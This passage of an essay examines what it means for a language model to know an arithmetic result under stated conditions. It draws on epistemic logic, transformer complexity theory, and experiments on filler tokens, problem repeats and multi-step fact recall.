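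Duc also has a version with no fixed limit, $K^\exists_i\,p$, which means that the agent can reliably infer $p$ in some finite time. Duc's agents can always use a general theorem prover, which eventually finds a proof of any theorem in their system. In this sense they know all those theorems, so they are again omniscient about their system. An agent that could check every possible proof in turn would "know" Fermat's last theorem in the same way. Duc's account is informative about a particular agent only when $n$ is a definite number.

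### Ola and the prime number of students

Infinitely many kinds of knowledge, one for each $n$, seem too many to Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, since we presumably have only one notion of knowing. Soysal gets back to one by fixing a threshold $\epsilon$, normally a few seconds. An agent believes $p$ if her procedure would return "Yes" within that time, and knows $p$ if the answer would also be correct:

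$$B\,p \iff A^{\le\epsilon}(p) = \text{“Yes”} \qquad\qquad K\,p \iff A^{\le\epsilon}(p) = \text{“Yes” and } p \text{ is true}$$

Soysal takes correctness as a minimum and allows for further conditions on knowledge.

To explain why being able to compute something quickly should be enough for believing it, Soysal starts from the view, which Stalnaker also defends, that knowing whether $p$ is a capacity to make one's actions depend on whether $p$. Soysal's character Ola has never thought about the number 19,822, but she can say immediately that 19,822 + 2 = 19,824 and could use that fact in a shop, so she already knows it. She also knows that her school has 6,299 students, and she orders the right amount of school gear. But when someone asks whether the number of students is prime, she is at a loss. It is prime, and this follows from what she knows, but none of her actions can depend on it yet.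 Likewise, she knows at once that 38,624 isn't prime, because it is even, but she might need three weeks to establish that 38,629 is prime.

Soysal's account counts more as belief than Audi's distinction does. For Soysal, someone who knows the rule about digits believes that 112 is not divisible by 3 even before she adds them up. The teacher who was surprised to have a sticker left over is a harder case. Soysal's simpler formulation, which concerns answers to questions, counts her as believing that 112 is not divisible by 3, because she would have answered correctly if asked. But she seems not to meet Soysal's broader formulation, which covers all behaviour, since nothing she did depended on the remainder. The broader formulation is closer to the original idea about action, but it is harder to test.

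An account like this has to avoid implying omniscience. If people believed every trivial consequence of their beliefs, they would also believe the consequences of those consequences, and so on to the end of any proof. Soysal's answer is that the computing needed for each step adds up. Suppose the threshold is five seconds, and Ola needs four seconds to confirm that 17 × 6 = 102 and another four to confirm that 23 × 4 = 92. She believes each of them, but she needs about eight seconds to answer whether both are true, so she doesn't yet believe the conjunction. Similarly, the product in a long multiplication is not easy to get from the two factors, even though each running sum is easy to get from the one before.

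Soysal fits this into Hintikka's framework by adding impossible worlds, such as one in which 4,837 × 6,291 is 30,429,557. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds such worlds unhelpful. A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate doesn't seem to be imagining an impossible position in which the move was safe, and it is hard to say what that position would be like. Schwarz thinks the player has the information but fails to access it. His objection to the worlds is fair, but the criterion can be kept without them, because in Soysal's model the agent's procedure determines which worlds count and therefore what she believes.

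### Known primes and families of questions

Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was $2^{43112609} - 1$. No mathematician would accept $p'$, defined as the first prime larger than that, as a known prime, even though the definition picks out exactly one number and a program that tried each candidate in turn would eventually print its digits. The best explanation Aaronson can find is that we have a method for writing out the digits of $2^k - 1$ in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but had no method for finding the next prime that was provably anywhere near as fast. Aaronson points out that, by this standard, mathematicians could come to know $p'$ by proving a general result, Cramér's conjecture, which puts a tight limit on the gaps between primes.

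The form of the question matters as well. Aaronson borrows an example from Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, since it is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1,600 − 9. Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson argues that when we say someone knows an answer, we often mean that she knows how to answer a whole family of similar questions in a reasonable time, as when we ask whether she knows Spanish or the rules of bridge. Confirming 43 × 37 is one of a family of multiplication problems, which the school method solves in about $n^2$ steps for $n$-digit numbers. Finding the factors of 1,591 is one of a family of factoring problems, for which the fastest method Aaronson cites takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$.

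If we assume that a person knows everything that follows logically from the facts she knows, we make her logically omniscient. Making the same assumption about the methods she knows can still leave her abilities limited. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham wrote down axioms for efficient computing. One of them states that if two functions are efficiently computable, then so is the result of applying one to the output of the other. The functions that follow from his axioms are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. An agent can therefore know how to compute all of these functions and still be unable to compute most others.

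Aaronson's standard is too coarse for the multiplication case, though. Long multiplication is a fast and familiar method, so anyone who can do it would count as knowing the product of 4,837 and 6,291, and the products of thousand-digit numbers too. Aaronson recognizes the general problem that theories about growth rates strictly apply only as questions get longer without limit, while any single question has a fixed size. Even perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes "only" some $10^{60}$ steps, a constant. In a footnote, Aaronson also wonders whether an account of what humans can compute should allow them pencil and paper, and if so, why not a computer. The answer would decide the multiplication case, but complexity theory doesn't supply it. Aaronson doesn't think the theory has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case of ever longer questions.

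### Knowing under stated conditions

These accounts differ on the opening case mainly because they are based on different conditions for answering. The table applies each account to that case, in which the model gets 4,837 × 6,291 wrong when it must answer at once and right when it can write out its working.

| Account | Only a direct answer allowed | A thousand reasoning tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
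| Hintikka's possible worlds | Known | Known |
| Halpern and colleagues | Not known, if a round is one direct answer | Known, if a round includes the reasoning |
| Duc | Not known within the time a direct answer takes | Known within the time the reasoning takes |
| Soysal | Not known | Known, if the reasoning fits within the threshold |
| Aaronson | Not known, if the model fails on such products generally | Known, if writing counts as part of the model's method |

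The simplest remedy is to put the conditions into the claim. Let us say that a model knows $p$ under conditions $c$, written $K_c\,p$, if $p$ is true and the model reliably gives the right answer when someone asks it about $p$ under those conditions and it has no reason to answer falsely. Let $p$ be the statement that 4,837 × 6,291 = 30,429,567. Then for the model in the opening case:

$$K_{\text{direct}}\,p \ \text{ is false} \qquad\qquad K_{1000\ \text{tokens}}\,p \ \text{ is true}$$

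These two claims can both be true, just as someone may be able to read a road sign with her glasses but not without them. They would contradict each other only if they specified the same conditions. We do make a mistake if we establish that the model knows the product with a thousand tokens, shorten this to "the model knows the product", and then apply the shortened claim to an answer the model had to give at once.

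The conditions $c$ should cover the form of the question and any filler text, written reasoning or tools that the model may use, as well as the number of tokens. The form of the question matters because, as with 1,591 and its factors, a model may be able to confirm or reject a product that it can't calculate. If someone asks whether 4,837 × 6,291 is 30,429,564, the model only has to notice that the last digit is wrong.

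This is close to a proposal about people, which is to specify what information is available to them for which purpose. Elga and Rayo argue in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) that a list of the information someone possesses can't account for her behaviour unless it specifies this. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they represent a state of mind as a family of sets of probabilities, each tied to the conditions of a choice, and new batches of obvious logical information become available as the person's attention shifts. Written reasoning looks a lot like this, since each line makes the next step obvious.

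But a person may lack access to an answer either because she stored it somewhere she can't get at just now or because she hasn't worked it out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes explanations of limited access that divide beliefs into fragments from those that concern how thinkers process their representations. The notation $K_c$ records when a model gets the answer right, but not whether a model that gets it wrong had the right answer stored.

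### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

Soysal's threshold of a few seconds is somewhat arbitrary, and Soysal doesn't deny it. Stalnaker had already accepted that the line between what we know and what we could find out with some effort may vary with the situation. But some cases are clear. A baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land doesn't know where to run.

How often a model gets the product right with no reasoning tokens, with a hundred and with a thousand doesn't depend on who is asking, even if the line moves with the situation and the use of the word "know" moves with it. With the notation $K_c$, we can state these success rates directly, without a cut-off for "easily". We still need a standard for "reliably", such as 95 correct answers out of 100, and that is partly a matter of choice too.

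Seconds are a poor unit for language models. Soysal considers only time, for simplicity, but on fast enough hardware a model can write a thousand tokens within a few seconds. With a threshold in seconds, moving the same network to faster chips could therefore give it thousands of new beliefs. Counting tokens avoids this problem. It also suggests a less arbitrary place to draw the line, between answers a model can give before writing any steps and answers that need written steps, because those steps lengthen the chain of computation. Filler text and repeated questions blur this line a little.

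### Does the budget include the option to start reasoning?

Suppose a model may use a thousand tokens to work out a product but immediately gives a wrong number. Whether it knew the product under those conditions depends on how it usually responds, because an agent that knows an answer must be disposed to choose a procedure that produces it, as well as able to run one. Duc makes the same demand by requiring that an agent can pick out a suitable procedure for the question it faces. So if a model with room to reason regularly starts working when it gets a long product, it knows the product under those conditions, and one immediate wrong answer doesn't change that. If it never reasons unless someone tells it to, it knows the product only when it has both a thousand tokens and an instruction to use them.

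A stronger objection to saying "knows" when the budget is large is that, before the model has written anything, it hasn't worked out the product and can't yet use it for anything else. Perhaps it is only able to come to know the product. The philosophers Bjerring and Skipper take a similar view of people. In their model, which Soysal criticises, an agent can come to believe the trivial consequences of her beliefs after a few steps of reasoning, but she doesn't believe them beforehand. Soysal replies that someone who can immediately say that the streets are wet already believes it. That is plausible for wet streets but much less so for a calculation that takes hundreds of tokens. Soysal describes an agent as "in a position to know" conclusions that take longer than the threshold, and that phrase suits a reasoning-dependent answer well. "Knows with a thousand tokens" is acceptable shorthand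 as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model has worked out the answer before the first token.

### Does a lucky guess count?

Duc's word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses, which would count as knowledge if a correct answer were enough. Similarly, a shooter who once hit a target a kilometre away doesn't have the ability to hit it if she couldn't count on doing it again.

A model's chance of guessing correctly depends on the question. Suppose it gets the first two digits of 30,429,567 from a rough estimate and the last from 7 × 1. It would guess the other five correctly about once in 100,000 attempts. If it is unsure of only one digit, it will be right about once in ten. On a yes-or-no question, it will be right half the time, but its chance of guessing the answers to twenty independent yes-or-no questions correctly is about one in a million.

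The choice of further questions is less obvious. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Soysal shows how to build this condition into the account, but it is hard to apply to arithmetic because the product could not have been different. A more useful requirement is that the same method should give right answers in similar cases. We could ask the model for 4,837 × 6,292 (30,434,404) and 4,838 × 6,291 (30,435,858). If it gets only the original product right, that answer looks like luck.

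But the model may have read that one product in its training data and remembered it, and Soysal rightly insists that someone can know a mathematical truth from reliable memory without being able to derive it. If the answer is remembered, the similar cases are the same question reworded or asked on other occasions, and how the model does on other products is irrelevant. Aaronson meets the same difficulty with the question of whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself). The question is hard if we treat it as one about large numbers in general, but trivial if we treat it as one about large numbers that end in 0. Which of these applies to a given person depends on whether she notices the 0. So we need some idea of how the model arrives at its answer before we can say what would count as reliable.

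## What can models answer without writing out the steps?

How a model arrives at an answer depends first on what its network can compute before it replies. Theorists have derived some limits on this computation from the architecture alone. To find out what a particular model can do within those limits, researchers have to make it answer immediately and count how often it is right.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

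Suppose each instruction in a list rearranges five cups in a row. You can find where each cup ends up by following the instructions one by one. A quicker method is to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that a list of 128 shrinks to 64, then to 32, and to a single rearrangement after seven rounds. The merging within a round can happen in parallel, but each round needs the result of the one before, and a longer list needs more rounds. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is, so at some length it should run out of layers. Moving the hand of a clock forward by a list of hours is easier, because the order doesn't matter and the network can add up all the hours at once.

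The complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of that length. These circuits can use gates that check whether more than half of their inputs are on, which makes counting easy. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. If some widely accepted conjectures hold, the class excludes both tracking cups through an arbitrary list of rearrangements and deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets.

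Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve if it may write $t(n)$ tokens before answering an input of length $n$. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left half means that a transformer writing about $t(n)$ tokens can do whatever a simple computer (a Turing machine) does in $t(n)$ steps. This assumes a slightly idealised transformer. The right half limits the gain, since a machine with roughly $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory could solve any problem the transformer solves this way. If the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the tokens add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which that many tokens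 help. A number of tokens proportional to the input's length is enough for the cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time solutions.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* makes the stricter assumption that the network stores every number with a fixed precision. This removes the counting gate and leaves a smaller class, $\mathsf{AC}^0$. With $T$ written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers could learn modular addition (adding as on a clock) without written steps. On three tasks that theorists believe to be serial, including combining a series of rearrangements, they needed many layers or failed. With written steps, even networks with few layers succeeded.

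### Why no theorem settles 4,837 × 6,291

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They imply that any given transformer fails when a list of rearrangements is long enough, but they don't give that length. In September 2026, He and colleagues measured it for small transformers, using 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five things. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, on lists of up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Models that had learned to work without written steps could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

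The theorems are even less help for multiplication. In long multiplication, a circuit can work out in parallel which columns will pass a carry on, so it doesn't have to handle the carries one at a time. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains multiplication for numbers of any length, so the looser limit doesn't rule out multiplying two numbers. The stricter limit does rule out multiplying arbitrarily long numbers, but again doesn't give a length at which this becomes impossible. It doesn't rule out multiplying four-digit numbers, because there are only 81 million pairs of them and a large enough network could in principle store every product in a table.

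A network may also fail at a task that it has enough layers to solve. He and colleagues included a task that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly at any length. At 128 steps, their models that didn't write out their reasoning got only a quarter of the answers right, because training hadn't found the circuit. So when a model gets 4,837 × 6,291 wrong, the reason may be its architecture or its training, and we can't tell which from theory alone.

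### Competition problems and random sums

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) uses 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt first showed ten other problems with only their answers, and the model then had to reply immediately with a number. Written reasoning of up to 12,000 tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on this set from 45.2 to 90.6 percent. Greenblatt thinks that more than 2 percent of the recorded answers are probably wrong, because of errors in copying the problems or for other reasons. But Opus 4.5 solved 97.6 percent of the easier problems when it could reason, so many of its remaining mistakes are probably real mistakes rather than errors in the recorded answers.

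One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, and Opus 4.5 gave it directly when it saw the problem five times. Under the same conditions, it failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. By the model's own estimate, both problems would take a strong high-school contestant three to four minutes. It solved about half of the problems in that range, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to which ones it will get right.

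Greenblatt also generated random arithmetic expressions, which models can't have memorised, with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers for five of the models, both when each problem was stated once and when it was repeated.

| Model | Competition problems, stated once | Stated five times | Random arithmetic, stated once | Stated ten times |
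|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 |

GPT-4 (2023) gained nothing from repeats. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus (2024), which went from 19.2 to 21.9 percent on the competition problems. For Opus 4.5, most of the benefit on arithmetic came from the first few repeats, and forty worked no better than five.

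### Chains of facts

A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them unless it writes the first one down. Greenblatt tested this in an experiment published at the start of January 2026. Each question required the model to work out a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and then use it to find another fact. One question asked for the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. This takes three steps: Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro got this question right, but it got the question wrong when the atomic number of nickel replaced Pushkin's age. Nickel's atomic number is 28, the 28th state was Texas, and its flower is the bluebonnet.

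Earlier tests of this kind had a weakness, because a model could sometimes guess the answer or recall it from a text that mentioned both facts together. Greenblatt tried to prevent this in several ways:

- The facts in a chain had little to do with each other, so that no document was likely to contain the whole chain.
- Each type of question had many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score under 5 percent.
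- Each step needed a real act of recall. "The 17th US president" wouldn't do, since the phrase is practically another name for Andrew Johnson.

Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single steps correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. So when it failed to answer a full question without writing out the steps, it almost always knew the individual facts it needed.

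Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step ones when given the numbers 1 to 300 as filler. Without filler, it answered 46 and 18 percent. GPT-4 had answered only 9.7 percent of two-step questions and 3.9 percent of three-step ones. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

The Gemini figures are less certain because nobody outside Google can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the start of the model's reply and putting twenty examples in the prompt, and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have reasoned sometimes without returning the reasoning. Greenblatt estimated the chance that this had significantly inflated the results at a little under 10 percent. If Gemini had been reasoning, it should also have done well on questions that take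 four steps, and it didn't. The unusual set-up could also have made its scores too low.

In a further test, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, so that the model only had to look them up. With the problem and the tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and over three quarters of the four-step ones. It evidently had enough layers to follow a chain of three steps when the facts were in the prompt, which counts against a shortage of layers as the cause of the failures on two-step and three-step questions. The model seems instead to have difficulty recalling facts from its own memory one after another.

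Recalling several facts in parallel and adding them up is easier for models than chaining them. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and asked whether by 2026 any could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. The answer is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave it directly in 128 out of 128 attempts.

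### The same products on thirteen models

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, published figures in July 2026 for products like the one in the opening case. They gave thirteen models the same 1,000 products of four-digit numbers, after ten solved examples, and asked for the answer immediately. They also used random arithmetic of Greenblatt's kind. These are the percentages that nine of the models got right without filler:

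| Model | Four-digit products | Random arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 | 12.4 |

The scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 may be too high. Models sometimes reason in writing when told not to, especially on hard problems, and the researchers discarded those replies, which left an easier set of problems. With most models, the researchers could prevent this by starting the reply themselves, as Greenblatt did, but the companies behind these three don't allow it. On the arithmetic task, for example, Opus 4.5 reasoned in writing in 61 percent of its replies when it produced its own filler, and scored 67.4 percent on the rest. It scored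 58.3 percent once the researchers had stopped it from reasoning.

Even with some allowance for this, some models can now answer 4,837 × 6,291 without writing out the steps, though GLM-4.7 probably still can't. A model can also be good at one kind of arithmetic and bad at another. Qwen3.5, for example, got nearly every product right but failed on four out of five random expressions. Newer models usually do better, and GPT-5.5 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on products, and Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on Greenblatt's chains of facts. More capable models have come out since July 2026, so these figures probably understate what the best ones can now do.

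Baherwani and colleagues add that frontier models cannot work out five-digit products without written reasoning. They give no figures, and this would be a very steep drop for models that get 98 or 99 percent of four-digit products right.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 on their own machines and had it multiply four-digit numbers directly, it got none right without examples and 90.6 percent right with ten. Through a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3 percent with the same ten examples. Ten examples can hardly teach a network to multiply, so it presumably already had the ability and the examples got it to reply in the right way. Anyone who tested it only without examples would have concluded that it couldn't do these multiplications directly.

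An overall score also doesn't show how reliably a model gets a given product right. Opus 4.5's 71.8 percent could mean that it always gets the same 718 products right, or that it gets each one right about seven times in ten. Greenblatt found that the problems a model solved with and without repeats were largely the same, so the first is probably closer to the truth. But testing whether a model reliably gets 4,837 × 6,291 right requires asking it that question several times.

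### Which tasks need the written steps

He et al. tested how much written reasoning contributes in four open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each model's reasoning with filler and made it answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13 to 33 percent of the problems, and the largest model did best. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for high-school students, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points.

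When the researchers kept only the first part of the reasoning, the largest model's score on that AIME closely followed how often the answer had already appeared in the text. With half of the reasoning kept, the answer had appeared for 38 percent of the problems, and the model got 33 percent right. So the model could rarely get from a half-written solution to the answer without writing out the remaining steps.

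These losses may overstate or understate how much needs writing out. A model trained to reason before answering is not used to answering without reasoning, and it might do better with a prompt designed for direct answers, as Qwen3.5 did on products. But MATH-500 comes from one of the collections that Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised when Greenblatt tested it, so models may have recalled some of the answers they still got right.

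On simple tasks, written reasoning often adds nothing. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, describe models that reason at length about simple queries without becoming more accurate. Baherwani and colleagues also asked models how many different variables a short piece of code assigns a value to, and most of the frontier models got nearly all the answers right without written steps. A network can recognise, sort and count in parallel. Written steps help most when a task involves intermediate results that the model can't work out or recall before it has to reply.

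### Does filler add computation?

Gao also asked a harder question, for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 20 percent of the time without filler and 80 percent of the time with a count from 1 to 300 as filler.

One explanation is that the network uses the extra positions to compute. But models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and perhaps a long pause before the answer merely suggests that this is a serious test where accuracy counts. A reader of *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* raised this objection, and Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5 by changing what the prompt said about the filler. These are the scores on the competition problems:

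| What the prompt said about the numbers | Were they there? | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about filler | No | 45.2 |
| They give extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1 |
| They are "distractor tokens" | Yes | 51.1 |
| Nothing about filler | Yes | 50.4 |
| They give extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8 |

The numbers helped regardless of their label in the prompt. Telling a model to expect numbers and then leaving them out made almost no difference. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, though the presence of filler might still affect how a model treats the task.

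Varying the filler's position is a better test. A language model reads from left to right, so it can't work on a question before reaching it. If filler helped only by setting the tone of the prompt, it should also help when placed before the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit products from 71.8 percent without filler to 80.7 percent. Repeating it before the question raised accuracy only to 73.4 percent.

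In July 2026, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined the activations of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. Some of their questions were small systems of equations. One sets the variable ab to 51 and the variable da to 2ab − 21, then asks for 3da − 79, so the model has to work out that da is 81 before it can get 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions rose from 31 to 61 percent. The researchers found the intermediate values in the activations at the filler positions, where the visible text was only dots.

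To check whether the answer depended on these activations, they took 409 pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but a different value in the middle. They then replaced the activations over one question's dots with those from the other. The model's answer changed in 35 percent of the pairs. Usually the new answer was wrong, but in 6 percent it was the correct answer to the other question. Both questions had the same dots, so a general effect of the dots can't explain this.

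Some of the evidence supports the objection. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in a smaller model, Qwen3-235B, from receiving any information from the earlier text, including the question. Without examples in the prompt, the model got 57.3 percent of products right with no filler, 60.9 percent with ordinary filler, and 60.7 percent with the blocked filler. The gain with blocked filler cannot have come from work on the question at those positions. Filler can also lower accuracy. With a list of animal names as filler, Qwen3.5 fell from 90.6 percent to about zero because it wrote at length instead of giving a short answer. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's random arithmetic from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, although the same filler had helped it with facts.

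So filler adds computation in DeepSeek V3, and very probably in Opus 4.5, where it helps only when placed after the question. The small gain in Qwen3-235B needs another explanation. These results are consistent with the theorem that filler can't replace written steps on serial tasks. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions, as expected if filler gives the network more positions to work in but no extra depth.

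A single wrong direct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't work out the answer without writing out the steps. Gemini 3 Pro failed the question about lead four times out of five when asked without filler, but it could usually answer correctly after a row of numbers.

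## When a direct answer is wrong, had the model found the right one internally?

Suppose a model answers 4,837 × 6,291 with 30,429,557, which is wrong by one digit. This could have happened in three ways. The network may have worked out only the product's rough size and last digit. It may have worked out the parts, such as the products of digits, without combining them. Or it may have worked out the right answer, 30,429,567, and then given another number. We can call the right answer uncomputed in the first case, uncombined in the second and unstated in the third.

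The reply looks the same in all three cases, but the model seems to have hidden knowledge only when it found the right answer and didn't state it. A model that has the facts but hasn't combined them is more like David Lewis, who held three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad but hadn't put them together. To tell the cases apart, researchers either control what a model could have learned or look at its activations.

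### Russ, Hay and a city called Showing

An experiment by Balesni and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a model can fail to find the right answer internally. They invented 693 triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-step question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 of the triplets, the training data included both single facts and the two-step question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for the test. They worded each question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples. The models therefore had plenty of practice at answering two-step questions directly, but not about the people in the test.

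The researchers trained four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the new two-step questions when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

Accuracy alone might miss a weak leaning towards the right city, so the researchers also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. They compared it with the loss on shuffled answers, which pair each question with the birthplace from another question. For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were almost the same throughout training, so on average these models gave the correct city about the same probability as a birthplace picked at random from the test.

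The models almost certainly had not computed the right city, or had not combined the facts needed to reach it. Their training rewarded direct answers to exactly this kind of question, so it should have taught them to state the city if it had been available in a usable form. Nothing in the set-up favoured withholding it. In principle, the city could still have been somewhere in the activations without affecting the output.

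It is harder to tell which step fails when a direct answer is wrong. One possible cause is that the layers store the two facts in the wrong order, as in the example of John Lennon and Yoko Ono. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50 percent. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into its early layers and the second facts into later ones, and direct answers still failed. They then trained the model to represent the spouse in layer 10 of 32 whenever it read a two-step question. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. This suggests that the model often failed at the first step, though the researchers checked only one layer and one position, and the spouse may have been represented in another form.

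A smaller experiment shows how a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about made-up entities. The model learned all the individual facts, and its training also included two-step questions that combined some pairs of them. It could then answer a new two-step question if the second fact had already been the second step of a question in training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it was trained.

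The model failed at the second step. By layer 5, the researchers could read the intermediate entity (Hay's role in the other experiment) from the activations. But the facts needed for the second step had appeared in training only as single questions, for which the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers just converted it into output. The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up a fact from an internal representation. When the researchers trained them further on single facts in that internal form, the model got many more of the two-step questions right. It also did so when the researchers made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the same parameters handled both steps.

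### When models do combine two facts

The failure with Russ and Hay is not a general limit on language models. Balesni and colleagues found three conditions in which models answered two-step questions directly:

- The training data always presented the two facts in the same document.
- The prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts from ten other triplets.
- The model had learned one fact in its original training and only the other was invented.

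The first condition is the weakest evidence of combining. If "Russ" and "Showing" always appear in one document, a model can learn to connect them without going through Hay. The third condition, which covers the question about Kevin's favourite programming language, is much stronger evidence. Over 63 types of such question, Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent correctly without written reasoning. It knew only about 65 percent of the real facts, which limited how many answers it could work out. The researchers don't know why one familiar fact makes such a difference.

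Scale probably matters too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models after ordinary pretraining with direct questions about a birth year they could find only through an intermediate person. Most models scored near random guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and it mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text were added. Much larger models do better, as Gemini 3 Pro's results on Greenblatt's chains of facts show. So a larger model may directly give the right answer where a smaller one has the facts but doesn't combine them.

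### Why a probe can find an answer the model never had

A more direct approach is to train a probe on the activations and test whether it recovers the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. But the question already determines the answer, so activations that merely encode 4,837 and 6,291 contain everything needed to work out the product. A powerful enough probe could learn to multiply, and would then output 30,429,567 even if the model can't multiply at all. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

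The usual precaution is to keep the probe simple. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can't multiply two numbers that the activations encode separately. But it can finish a calculation that the model has nearly completed. Suppose the activations contained the seven column sums of the long multiplication, before any carrying. A linear probe could weight them by powers of ten and get the exact product:

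$$7 + 66\cdot 10 + 49\cdot 10^2 + 124\cdot 10^3 + 70\cdot 10^4 + 56\cdot 10^5 + 24\cdot 10^6 = 30{,}429{,}567$$

The model might never have added the parts of the answer together. So when a simple probe finds an answer the model didn't state, that is fairly good evidence that the model computed the parts, but much weaker evidence that it combined them.

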